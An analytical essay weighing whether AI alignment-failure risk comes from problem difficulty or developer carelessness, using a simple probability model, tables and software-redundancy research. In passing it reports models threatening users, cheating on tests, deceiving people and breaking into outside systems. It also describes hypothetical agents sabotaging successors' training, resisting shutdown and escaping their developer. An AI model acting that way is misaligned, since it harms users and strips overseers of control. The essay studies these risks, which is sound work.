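# Whether alignment failure risk comes from problem difficulty or developer carelessness

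## Two explanations for alignment failure

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developer intended. Developers train a modern system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They adjust billions of numbers inside it until its outputs score well, then test it to see how it behaves. A system that scores well may have learned the intended goal, or a different goal that scores equally well in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by a large group of experts, calls a system misaligned if it tends to act against the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Its example is a chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and expose them, which nobody had intended.

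*Alignment failure* here means that a developer builds a highly capable AI system that pursues goals the developer did not intend, causing serious harm or loss of human control. It does not include minor cases such as a chatbot making threats. The worry grows as systems improve, because they become harder to check. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares this to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice struggles to spot a grandmaster's.

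*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* describes one way alignment could fail. The leading developer aligns a powerful model by finding and fixing its faults and, encouraged by that success, builds a much stronger one. The old methods fail on the new model, in ways the developer could fix with some tinkering. But the new model is clever enough to pass the tests that exposed its predecessor's faults, and the developer discovers the problem too late. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes a slower route. AI companies now let AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, write most of their research code and check much of one another's work. A misaligned agent could tamper with the training and testing of its successor, so that each generation inherits the fault and is more capable than the last.

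Nothing on that scale has happened, but in 2026 AI agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into or probed computer systems outside those companies. Pistillo and colleagues class such incidents as the first real cases of "bounded" loss of control, which people can still contain.

Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, lead the field in late 2026, with Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba also in the race. *AI #195*, a November issue of Zvi's weekly newsletter, lists GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Neon among the leaders' newest models. None of these companies has a dependable method of alignment. Pistillo and colleagues quote Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who wrote in September 2026 that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree".

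### Difficulty and effort

If one of these developers does fail, either the problem was too hard for it or it did too little about the problem. In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes a "problem profile", which nobody controls, from a "competence profile", which is largely up to us. His examples of the problem profile include which kinds of training lead a system to scheme against its developer, and how much performance a developer gives up by keeping a system's reasoning readable.

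*Difficulty* is how much work and skill it takes to align a system of a given capability. It is a property of the problem and is the same for anyone using the same methods. *Effort* is the time, staff, computing power, skill and willingness to stop that one developer brings. Carlsmith's competence is broader than effort because it covers a whole civilisation, including its shared research and rules as well as each company's conduct. Choosing a safer training method counts as effort, even though developers don't determine which methods are safer.

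Nobody knows how difficult alignment is. An Anthropic paper described a range of possibilities. At the optimistic end, methods that existed in 2023, when it was published, would mostly be enough. In the middle, success would take a substantial scientific and engineering programme. At the pessimistic end, no method would work and nobody should build very advanced systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, uses his colleague Chris Olah's difficulty scale, which runs from trivial through the steam engine and the Apollo programme to P versus NP, an open problem in mathematics. Hubinger thinks current models are pretty well aligned, but he still takes the Apollo level seriously because he expects the hard part to begin when people can no longer check models' behaviour by reading through it. Other researchers have become less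 worried. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work, told Transformer in *No, alignment isn't solved* that current strategies will be enough because developers can fail many times and learn from each failure.

### The argument from difficulty

People who put the risk down to difficulty can reason as follows.

- **D1.** The difficulty of alignment mainly determines the risk of alignment failure.
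- **D2.** That difficulty is the same for every developer.
- **D3.** So each developer faces about the same odds of failure.
- **D4.** So concentrating AI development in the hands of the most careful developer helps little.

If alignment is hard enough, careful developers would fail just as careless ones would. Some evidence supports this. Much of a careful developer's work is testing, but Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned. Models have also become better at recognising tests and behaving accordingly. A developer that runs twice as many of these tests may therefore learn little more than a careless one. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* says in a parenthesis that if alignment is hard, a safety-conscious developer who gets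 to superintelligence first kills everyone too.

D4 matters a good deal because concentration has downsides of its own. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research group Forethought, examines a merger of all Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. It tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do net harm because it would put so much power in so few hands. If the careful leader hardly lowers the risk of alignment failure, there is little benefit to weigh against that harm.

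D2 is close to true by definition, at least for developers who use the same methods, but it does not by itself imply D3. Two students who sit the same exam face the same questions, and one may still be much likelier to pass. Their odds are similar only if the exam is so hard, or so easy, that preparation makes almost no difference. So D3 follows only if "mainly" in D1 means that differences in effort among real developers barely change the odds.

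D3 also covers only developers who decide to build. In the pessimistic case, care helps only if it leads a developer to refuse to build, and a developer who refuses does not fail. Whether the refusal protects anyone else depends on which other developers are close to building a similar system.

### The argument from effort

The rival argument has the same shape.

- **E1.** The risk of alignment failure varies with a developer's caution, rigour and resources.
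- **E2.** Developers differ in caution, rigour and resources.
- **E3.** So it matters who leads.

*Caution* is a developer's willingness to give up speed, profit or position to lower risk. *Rigour* is the thoroughness of its alignment work, and *resources* are the people, money and computing power it can spend on that work. A developer can have one of these without the others, so a rich developer may still be reckless.

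The clearest case for this argument is a developer who knows what to do but does not take the time. In the steam-engine essay's second scenario, the leading company can align a superintelligent system, but the work is slow. The company skips it because it fears losing to a competitor or because its leader wants power. The essay's example of how an easy problem can still go wrong is Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes in 1769 and allegedly drove it into a wall. Engineers of the time could have built brakes, but no earlier steam device had needed them.

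Transformer quotes Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, as saying that risk is "very elastic to how much people try". He thinks that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could together reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science, believes that safe and aligned AI is possible but that companies will not produce it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the level of risk society accepts from nuclear reactors.

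Greenblatt's and Russell's remarks support E1 but leave E2 open, because Greenblatt has in mind the whole world trying harder and Russell is talking about the companies as a class. If every developer cut the same corners under the same pressure, carelessness, roughly effort that falls short of what the risk called for, would explain every failure, but it still would not matter who leads. The steam-engine essay comes close to this position. It says that a sufficiently safety-conscious leader would help in the rushed scenario, but that no frontier company has credibly shown it would do the right thing when the time came. This is a reason for a *common rule*, a limit on speed or risk that binds every developer at once, but only a weak reason to promote one company over the rest.

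The two arguments conflict only at D1 and E1, over how much of the risk a developer can remove by trying harder. The answer depends on the formula used to combine difficulty and effort. D2 and E2 are compatible, because D2 is about the problem and E2 is about the people working on it.

### Three things that "concentration" runs together

*Concentration* means that one or a few developers build advanced AI, and its opposite is diffusion. Those who favour concentration tend to hope for a combination of fewer developers, a more careful developer in front and a longer lead, but any of these can happen without the others.

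Fewer developers should mean less racing, since each has fewer rivals. Forethought doubts that the effect is as large as it looks. Teams inside a single project could race one another, and China might respond to a Western merger by merging its own projects and speeding up. A merger would also end some benefits of competition, because rivals scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than one another.

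*Lead time* is how many months the leading developer is ahead of the next, and so how long it can slow down before a rival overtakes it. It can grow while the number of developers stays the same, if one pulls ahead, and it can shrink as the number falls, for example if a Western merger provoked a faster Chinese effort. Current leads are short. According to *AI #195*, GPT-6.2 Astra already matches Claude Fable on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability into one score. The gap between countries is only slightly wider. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September 2026 estimate by Mozilla that closed American models lead open-weight ones, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, by just over four months. A company that took a year for alignment work before its next big step would therefore be passed.

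D4 and E3 are both claims about a careful leader, but merging developers into a single project does not select for caution. Forethought points out that if a government merges its developers to beat China, pausing at the crucial moment may become politically harder, even with a bigger lead, because the project exists to win. A single project could be anything from a monopoly that gives a small, well-connected group unchecked power to an accountable project with real checks. Forethought judges that the difference between good and bad versions matters much more than whether there is one project or several. Diffusion also has good and bad versions, depending largely on regulation.

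A common rule could slow development without any concentration. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would bind at most those three developers unless others join or governments adopt its standards.

### What difficulty is not

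Building a capable system and aligning it are different tasks. Carlsmith describes each developer as having a "capability frontier", the most powerful system it has built so far, and a "safety range", the most powerful system it could build safely. Risk arises when the frontier moves beyond the range. If capable AI is hard and expensive to build, poorer developers drop out and the field concentrates without any intervention, but hard alignment doesn't force anyone out, because a developer can build and sell a system without aligning it. For the same reason, a merged project with everyone's computing power would very likely push the frontier forward, but would widen the safety range only if it chose to use that computing power on safety.

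Alignment work and commercial work partly overlap. Anthropic regards reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, as real safety research that also makes money. A developer can therefore do a good deal of alignment work for purely commercial reasons, as long as it is profitable.

Misuse by people is a separate danger. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) sort risks partly by who has the bad intent. In misuse it is the user, such as a hacker who instructs a system to attack a power station against the developer's wishes. In misalignment the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. A third category is mistakes, such as when an agent burns out a power line because it did not know the line needed repair. The categories can overlap, as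 when a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company.

Better alignment does not remove misuse and may add to it, since a system that reliably obeys its users will also obey bad ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think some approaches in principle need not. The distinction between misalignment and misuse matters for concentrating development because part of the case for doing so concerns misuse. Forethought thinks a single project would probably make it harder for criminals and weaker states to steal a dangerous model. That may be a good reason to concentrate, but it has no bearing on whether the leader's system will pursue the goals its developer intended. The main drawback of concentration, that a small group could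 use a well-aligned system for its own ends, is also separate from that question.

"Risk as difficulty set against effort" covers D1, E1 and the step from D2 to D3. "Whether developers who face equal odds fail together" examines whether equal odds make the number of developers irrelevant, which D4 depends on. The sections on carelessness and competition test E2, and the section on whether different developers' systems fail alike compares D3 with evidence from tests and incidents. "What published risk estimates assume" examines whether forecasters' numbers assume D1 and E1, and "Whether a careful leader would make others safer" tests E3 and D4.

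## Risk as difficulty set against effort

Extra effort cannot lower the risk by the same amount for every problem, because probabilities stop at 0 and 100%. A developer who is almost sure to succeed has little risk left to remove, and one who is almost sure to fail may gain very little from trying harder. A formula that combines effort and difficulty and stays within those two limits is enough to test D1 and D3.

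### A simple model

Suppose a developer fails when the difficulty of the problem, plus some luck, exceeds the developer's effort. Let d stand for difficulty, which is the same for everyone, and e for one developer's effort. If luck follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve that statisticians often use for yes-or-no outcomes, the probability of failure is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(e − d))

where exp(x) means 2.718 raised to the power x. A developer whose effort exactly matches the difficulty fails half the time. The probability falls towards zero as effort pulls ahead of difficulty and climbs towards one as effort drops behind.

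Nobody has measured d or e for alignment, so the numbers below only illustrate how the formula behaves and are not estimates for real companies. The example compares a careful developer with e = 2 and a careless one that could also have reached 2 but stopped at e = 0. Each developer faces an easy, a middling and a hard problem.

| Difficulty | Careful developer (e = 2) | Careless developer (e = 0) | Difference |
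|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (d = −4) | 0.25% | 1.8% | 1.6 points |
| Middling (d = 1) | 27% | 73% | 46 points |
| Hard (d = 6) | 98.2% | 99.8% | 1.6 points |

According to D3, each developer faces about the same odds of failure. This is nearly right for the easy and hard problems, where care changes the probability of failure by less than two percentage points. It is badly wrong for the middling problem, where the careless developer fails almost three times as often as the careful one. The difference exceeds ten points for every d between about −2 and 4. The argument from difficulty therefore holds only if the problem's difficulty is well outside the range over which developers' efforts vary.

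Care matters equally at every difficulty when measured by odds, the probability of failing divided by the probability of succeeding. The careless developer's odds are 7.4 times the careful developer's in all three rows. On the easy problem, this makes the careless developer about seven times as likely to fail. On the hard problem, it makes the careful developer about seven times as likely to succeed, at 1.8% against 0.25%. Someone can truthfully make carelessness on an easy problem look important by reporting that it multiplies the risk sevenfold, or trivial by reporting that it adds 1.6 points. Anyone deciding which developer should lead needs the difference in points, because it measures how much harm the choice can be expected to prevent. If failure means extinction, though, 1.6 points is still a large difference.

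"Hard" in the table also means hard relative to the effort developers make. If the careful developer could reach e = 6, its risk on the hard problem would fall to 50%, while the careless developer's would stay at 99.8%. Anyone who defends D3 on the grounds that the problem is hard is also assuming that no real developer comes close to the effort it requires.

### What uncertainty about difficulty does

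Nobody knows which row applies. Someone who gives the three difficulties equal weight should put the careful developer's risk at 42% and the careless developer's at 58%. This 16-point difference is much smaller than in the middling case and much larger than in the other two. The careless developer's odds of failure are now only 1.9 times the careful developer's.

Almost all of that difference comes from the case where the problem is of middling difficulty. With a 10% chance of middling difficulty, the difference shrinks to 6 points, and with a 50% chance it grows to 24. On this model, how much someone thinks it matters who leads depends mostly on how likely they think middling difficulty is. Two people can agree on the overall risk and still disagree about the value of a careful leader, if one expects a middling problem and the other expects either a trivial or a hopeless one.

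About 33 percentage points of the careful developer's 42% risk come from the case where the problem is hard. If that developer could recognise a hard problem beforehand and refuse to build, its own risk would fall to about 9%. Being careful lowered its risk by 16 points, about half as much.

Anthropic made learning which scenario it faces a top priority, and planned to sound the alarm if the evidence pointed to the pessimistic one. It also warned that the worst scenarios could look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. If so, a careful developer might not learn that the problem is hard until it has failed to solve it.

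### Why carelessness has no fixed share of the risk

The model gives no single answer for how much of the risk is due to carelessness, although D1 says that difficulty "mainly" determines the risk, which sounds like a claim about shares.

The risk is 0.25% for a careful developer on the easy problem and 73% for a careless developer on the middling problem, a rise of about 73 points. The share of this rise due to carelessness depends on which cause changes first. If difficulty increases first, the risk rises from 0.25% to 27%, and carelessness then raises it to 73%, so carelessness accounts for 63% of the rise. If the developer becomes careless first, the risk rises from 0.25% to only 1.8%, so carelessness accounts for 2% of the rise and the added difficulty for the rest.

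Neither order is more correct than the other. Carelessness adds little risk on an easy problem and a lot on a middling one, so its share depends on whether difficulty has already changed. One could average the two orders, as some economists do when they divide a joint cost, and give carelessness 33%. One could also measure the rise in the logarithm of the odds, where difficulty contributes five units and carelessness two. Carelessness then gets 29% in either order, but only because the formula adds effort and difficulty on that scale. This is also a share of the rise in log-odds, whereas people worry about the probability of failure.

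After a real failure, the same ambiguity could lead two investigators to different conclusions that both look sound. One who takes the problem's difficulty as given and asks what the company could have done would blame the company, while one who takes corner-cutting as normal in the industry and asks what was special about this system would blame the problem's difficulty.

A better question is how much the risk would fall if a developer took more care at the same level of difficulty. This question has one answer for each level, and that answer is what matters for choosing a leader. It also turns D1 into a debatable question about where alignment falls on the difficulty scale.

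### How hard people expect alignment to be

Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) ranks difficulty by the technique needed to align transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society on a large scale. At level 1, systems follow the common-sense meaning of their instructions more or less by default. At level 2, developers also need human feedback to correct edge cases, and at level 3 they need feedback generated by AI systems as well. From level 4, good behaviour is no longer reassuring, because a system may have learned to fool its supervisors. At levels 4 to 6, developers need AI systems that help people supervise other AI systems, do research on better supervision, and work with tools for inspecting a model's internal processes. At level 7, researchers must run experiments on dangerous systems while they can still contain them. Level 8 requires a theory worked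 out in advance, level 9 requires a replacement for deep learning, and level 10 has no solution.

Martin warns that the steps are uneven, with big jumps after levels 5 and 7, so the ladder cannot be converted into values of d. It does show where carelessness matters. At the bottom of the scale, his main concerns are unusually reckless actors, misuse, and institutional mistakes on technically easy problems. The model partly supports this. On the easy problem, taking care would prevent six out of seven of the careless developer's failures. But there are few failures to begin with, so carelessness can be the main cause of the risk even though the risk is small.

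*How difficult is AI Alignment?*, a 2024 follow-up, estimates that the same amount of progress takes many more resources at level 7 than at level 3, and that checking whether a technique has worked also takes more. At low levels a developer can rely on high scores in tests of truthfulness, but at high levels even long, realistic simulations of a system's use may be falsely reassuring. In the model's terms, doubling a safety budget adds less e as difficulty rises, so a rich developer's advantage over a poor one may shrink.

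#### The pessimists

The best-known case that alignment is very difficult is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He would accept a powerful system that had less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thinks the field is not on course to achieve even that with existing techniques.

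He thinks alignment is possible, and that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He gives the example of neural networks, most of which used a fragile mathematical function called the sigmoid for decades, until researchers discovered that a much simpler one worked far better. He expects the solutions to alignment to be similarly simple, but expects developers to face the decisive test without them.

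He thinks the problem is deadly because of the *first critical try*. Developers can learn from weaker systems, but if the first system able to kill everyone is misaligned, they get no second attempt. A small extension of the model shows how much this matters. Suppose developers could make a hundred independent attempts at the hard problem, that failures did no harm, and that developers could recognise success. The careful developer would then have an 84% chance of succeeding at least once, and the careless developer 22%. With one attempt, their chances are 1.8% and 0.25%. Care therefore adds less than two percentage points to the chance of success with one attempt, but 62 with a hundred. The assumption that developers would recognise success is generous, since a deceptive system might look like a success.

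Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares put the conclusion more bluntly in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If any company or group builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, they write in a passage quoted by Lawfare, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". In *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a supplement on the book's website, they add that even if success were remotely possible with today's technology, a company would almost unavoidably fumble it, given the competence and seriousness they see now. They regard even the more cautious companies as reckless, so on their view neither the problem's difficulty nor developers' carelessness gives a reason to prefer one company.

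Soares has rejected a pure D1 reading of his own views, although their position might seem to fit it. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he calls it "flatly false" that he is pessimistic because the problem is extraordinarily hard technically. He considers it a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, perhaps somewhat trickier than usual, and says he has little hope because almost nobody works on the hard parts. The hard part he has in mind is that a system's abilities may suddenly start to work far outside its training while its good behaviour does not. He imagines a team that trains a system to accept being switched off in many games and simulations and concludes that alignment was easy. The system then becomes much more capable and starts to resist shutdown because being switched off would interfere with its goals.

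Soares's diagnosis and a diagnosis of extreme difficulty give the same result in the model, because only the difference between e and d affects it. Adding five units to the difficulty has the same effect as taking five units of effort from every developer. The two diagnoses differ over the remedy. If the whole field neglects the right questions, more people working on them for longer could rescue the situation. Replacing one of today's leading companies with another would not, since Soares thinks that nearly all current research avoids the problem.

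#### Easy problems that allow one attempt

The need to succeed on the first critical try is also a concern for optimists. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger expects Anthropic to manage a problem at the steam-engine level, where the task is to train away faults that people can easily detect. He allows that Anthropic could still fail, which he thinks would be especially embarrassing.

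The history of steam power is less comforting than the label suggests. Early engines often exploded and killed people, and engineers learned what to fix from these accidents. Cugnot's missing brakes were a simple fault, but a crash is a dangerous way to discover one. A problem that looks easy to people who can rebuild the engine after each explosion may be moderate or hard for people who get one attempt, so its value of d should be higher than the engineering alone suggests.

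How much higher depends on whether dangerous faults first appear in harmless systems. If they do, developers get their retries early, which is roughly why Adrià Garriga-Alonso, whom Transformer quotes, is optimistic. In an essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky predicts instead that many faults will not appear naturally until a system is already dangerous. His leading example is a system that behaves well to deceive its programmers. He concedes that researchers could try to provoke such faults early, but says this would work only if they foresee the right ones and their laboratory fixes carry over to the real system.

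#### Those in between

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book, accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but denies that Yudkowsky's argument comes close to showing that it is certain. It also expresses concern that overconfidence at MIRI has damaged the credibility of the issue. Rejecting near-certainty is enough to give some probability to alignment being moderately difficult, and therefore some value to developers' care.

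Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, thinks that aligning the first AI systems of roughly human ability could plausibly be trivial or extremely hard. He favours measures that help even if they only partly succeed, and help more the better they succeed. One example is a competitive AI company that cares more about alignment than its rivals do, though he admits that it is hard for outsiders to know whether they can trust such a company.

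Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagree about the shape of the curve as well as the difficulty. Karnofsky's view resembles the formula, in which each bit of effort lowers the risk somewhat. Yudkowsky believes that practically all the difficulty lies in getting below a near-certainty of killing everyone, and that only slightly more effort would then bring the chance under 5%. In the formula, going from 99% to 5% takes about 7.5 units of effort, nearly four times the gap between the careful and the careless developer, so Yudkowsky's curve is much steeper. On such a steep curve, two developers face about the same risk unless the drop falls between their levels of effort, and in that case the risk depends almost entirely on which of them leads.

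*How hard a problem is alignment?*, a forum post from early 2026, estimates the size of the problem in person-years, each one a person working full time for a year. The author used AI models to make the estimates. Steam-engine safety took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and the Apollo Moon landings, including the rocketry that led up to them, took roughly 3.5 million. Alignment has had between 3,600 and 27,000 so far, with a middle value of about 10,000. The author guesses that the work is 10% to 20% complete, which would put the whole job at 50,000 to 100,000 person-years, and concludes that alignment is harder than steam-engine safety and probably easier than Apollo.

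That total is uncertain because the AI models disagreed about how much work the field had done, and the share completed is the author's own judgement. Person-years can also be a misleading measure of difficulty. By the same count, mathematicians have put only 3,000 to 6,000 into P versus NP, which remains unsolved, perhaps because it needs a new idea that more money and staff would not guarantee. Still, if alignment needs more labour and no unforeseeable breakthrough, the estimate places it at a level of difficulty where effort matters most. The author does not expect the field to finish in time at its current rate of growth.

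#### What the developers say

Developers' statements mostly favour the middle of the difficulty range. Anthropic declined to choose among its scenarios but expected its safety research to have the largest effect in the intermediate ones. It wrote that the stakes of anything it did would be much lower in the optimistic scenario. This matches the table, where care is most valuable in the middle row.

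In a January 2026 post titled *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". He had not taken it for granted that developers could keep language models aligned while greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. Some early models given a lot of this training cheated on tests or deceived people. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also describes models that become better aligned as they become more capable, but argues that the improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes. A developer could therefore fail less often each year and still cause more expected harm, because each failure would do more damage.

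In June 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which can kill large numbers of people "if designed or operated poorly". He was arguing for a regulator modelled on the American agency that certifies aircraft. The comparison attributes the danger to poor work and implies that good work would largely avoid it, which is a claim about how hard the problem is as well as how to regulate it. In the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares call a similar comparison he made before Congress disingenuous, given how likely he thinks catastrophe is.

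Companies that sell AI have an interest in believing that alignment is solvable, so their optimism is somewhat weaker evidence. But their statements, like much outside opinion, leave open the possibility that the difficulty is intermediate. Only someone nearly certain that the difficulty is at one extreme can accept D3 on those grounds, and among the people cited here Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to that certainty.

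### Whether developers really share one difficulty

One objection to the model is that it assigns every developer the same d, even though difficulty depends on the methods a developer chooses. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* gives the example of Constitutional AI, which trains a model on AI-generated feedback guided by written principles. This method might be enough to align a plain language model but fail for an equally capable agent built by deep reinforcement learning. Agents built from several connected language models may also be easier to check than one large system trained end to end, because more of their reasoning is visible.

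Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* considers three sources of misalignment. At the start of 2024 he estimated the chance that each would prove catastrophic. He gave 5% to 10% for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and has since cut that to between 1% and 5%. He gave 10% to 15% for reinforcement learning that accidentally favours a misaligned personality. He gave the highest estimate, 20% to 25%, for heavy reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks such as running a business, because gathering money and power helps with almost any such task. He still finds this the most worrying source, although developers had done little training of that kind when he wrote. If he is right, a developer that avoided such training would have an easier alignment problem than one that relied on it.

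The model can absorb this objection. Let d be the difficulty when a developer uses the safest known method, and let m be the extra difficulty that a particular developer adds by using another. The formula becomes

P = 1 / (1 + exp(e − m − d))

and the extra difficulty acts exactly like missing effort. A developer with e = 2 that picks a method with m = 2 has a 73% chance of failing on the middling problem, the same as the careless developer in the table. Keeping D2 true in this way costs the argument from difficulty something, because D3 can now fail even when two developers work equally hard.

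Whether the choice of method was careless depends on what the developer knew. A company lacks caution if it knows of a safer method but rejects it because it is slower or performs worse. It is refusing to accept the *safety tax*, the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building the aligned version of a system. If nobody yet knows which method is safer, one company may pick the safer one by luck and face much less risk than another that was just as careful. A difference in risk between two developers therefore does not prove a difference in care.

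Developers can also choose how capable a system to build, and difficulty is defined only for a given level of capability. Martin reports that Leike and others know of no method that would work for systems of unlimited power, but think it would be enough to align one that could take over alignment research. A developer with that aim faces a smaller d than one that goes straight to superintelligence. Yudkowsky replies in the MIRI essay that a weak system is safe the way a sponge is, and that building one does not stop another company from building something deadly six months later. He thinks the relevant difficulty is that of aligning a system powerful enough to prevent this, which a developer cannot reduce by building a weaker one.

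The choice of method distinguishes developers only if they choose different methods. Hubinger expects training on long real-world tasks to spread because it has great economic value. If every leading company adopts it for that reason, m rises for all of them, and they share the added difficulty even though each company chose it.

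## Whether developers who face equal odds fail together

Developers who adopt the same risky training method may all end up with the same fault, or only some of them may. The argument from difficulty depends on which happens. D3 covers only each developer's own chance of failing, not how many would fail together. If all developers face the same odds, it doesn't matter which one builds advanced AI, but the number who build it may still matter a lot. D4, the claim that concentration helps little, therefore needs a further assumption about how correlated the developers' failures are.

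### Five developers with a 20% risk each

Suppose that a single alignment failure anywhere would be fatal for everyone, and that each developer has a 20% chance of failing. With one developer, the risk is 20%. With five developers whose failures are independent, meaning that one developer's failure doesn't change the odds for the others, the chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one fails is about 67%. Going from five developers to one would reduce the risk by about 47 percentage points, even if no developer became more careful.

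If the failures are perfectly correlated, either all five developers fail or none does, and the risk is 20% however many developers there are. D4 then follows from D3.

*Correlated failure* means that developers tend to fail or succeed together because they share methods, suppliers, pressures or the same hard problem. The true correlation is probably somewhere between zero and one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that nobody can align advanced AI, and that otherwise each developer fails independently with a probability of 11.1%. Each developer's overall risk is then 20%, half of it from a shared cause, and the chance that at least one of five developers fails is 50%. Having one developer instead of five would cut that chance to 20%, because adding developers increases only the independent part of the risk.

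### Why a shared problem makes failures coincide

Software engineers worked out the mathematics of this problem in the 1980s. Builders of aircraft and reactor controls hoped to make their software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the programs vote. This works well if the programs rarely make mistakes on the same input.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, considered randomly chosen teams that work without any contact. For each input, let θ be the proportion of all possible teams whose program would fail on it. Two randomly chosen programs both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is the square of the average θ plus the variance of θ, which measures how much θ differs between inputs. Programs therefore fail independently only if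 practically every input is equally hard, and otherwise even teams that have never met tend to fail together.

The same reasoning applies to alignment if possible levels of difficulty take the place of inputs. In the mixed example, θ is 100% in a tenth of cases and 11.1% in the rest. Two developers would both fail 11% of the time, compared with 4% if their 20% risks were independent. If one fails, the chance that the other also fails is 56% instead of 20%.

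D2 therefore produces some correlation by itself, as long as nobody knows how hard the shared problem is. In the previous section's model, a careful developer facing an easy, middling or hard problem with equal probability had a 42% risk of failure. Five such developers facing the same problem, each with its own luck, have a 60% chance of at least one failure and a 30% chance that all five fail. If their risks were independent, those chances would be 93% and 1.3%.

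This correlation comes partly from not knowing how hard alignment is. A program runs on many inputs, but humanity faces only one alignment problem, with one difficulty. Someone who learned that the problem was of middling difficulty would go back to treating the five developers' failures as independent, and would put the chance of at least one failure at 79%. Uncertainty about difficulty supports D4 only if almost all the probability lies at the extremes, where every developer fails or every developer succeeds. Yudkowsky's steep curve would also make developers fail or succeed together.

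### What happened when programmers worked separately

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers gave them all the same specification and told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests to be accepted, and then ran on a million more.

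Six of the programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened about 126 times. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Some programmers had made the same subtle mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line at an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero.

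Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. When they asked the programmers which parts had caused the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. They also suggest that compilers and tests may catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. This second explanation is worrying for AI, because developers who run similar safety tests may remove the faults that differ between their systems and keep those they share. Their systems would then fail less often, but a larger proportion of the remaining failures would happen together.

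The experiment used one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. Bishop, in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, says the launch problem may be close to a worst case, because its logic hides many errors until particular inputs expose several at once. But he reports the same pattern in other experiments, where shared faults usually came from the specification given to every team. In one project on reactor shutdown software, specification faults made up 12 of the 104 faults found at first and 10 of the 18 that survived acceptance testing.

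Separate teams do not always fail together. Bishop describes a later refinement of Eckhardt and Lee's theory, in which teams that use different development methods find different inputs hard. Their programs can then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In one experiment, a fault in one program could only produce a wrong 1 and a fault in another could only produce a wrong 0, so the two never failed on the same input. AI developers might gain some of this protection if they used really different training methods, but having more developers would not be enough if they all used the same methods.

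Developers have economic reasons to rely on the same training recipe. Training an advanced system costs far more than running it, so most organisations would sooner pay to use an existing one than train their own. A competitor that does train its own has good reason to copy what has already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. But two developers can use the same algorithm and still get different results if the final stage of training uses different data or targets different tasks, so how alike today's models are is an empirical question.

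### Three ways failures could combine

The numbers so far are based on the assumption that one failure is enough for disaster, and this assumption matters as much as the correlation does. Under an *any-failure rule*, one misaligned system causes disaster even if the others are aligned. Under a *leader rule*, the outcome depends only on whether the leading developer fails. Under a *one-success rule*, a single aligned system protects everyone, so disaster happens only if all developers fail. The table gives the risk of disaster when each developer has a 20% chance of failing.

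| | One developer | Five, independent | Five, mixed case | Five, perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-failure rule | 20% | 67% | 50% | 20% |
| Leader rule | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| One-success rule | 20% | 0.03% | 10% | 20% |

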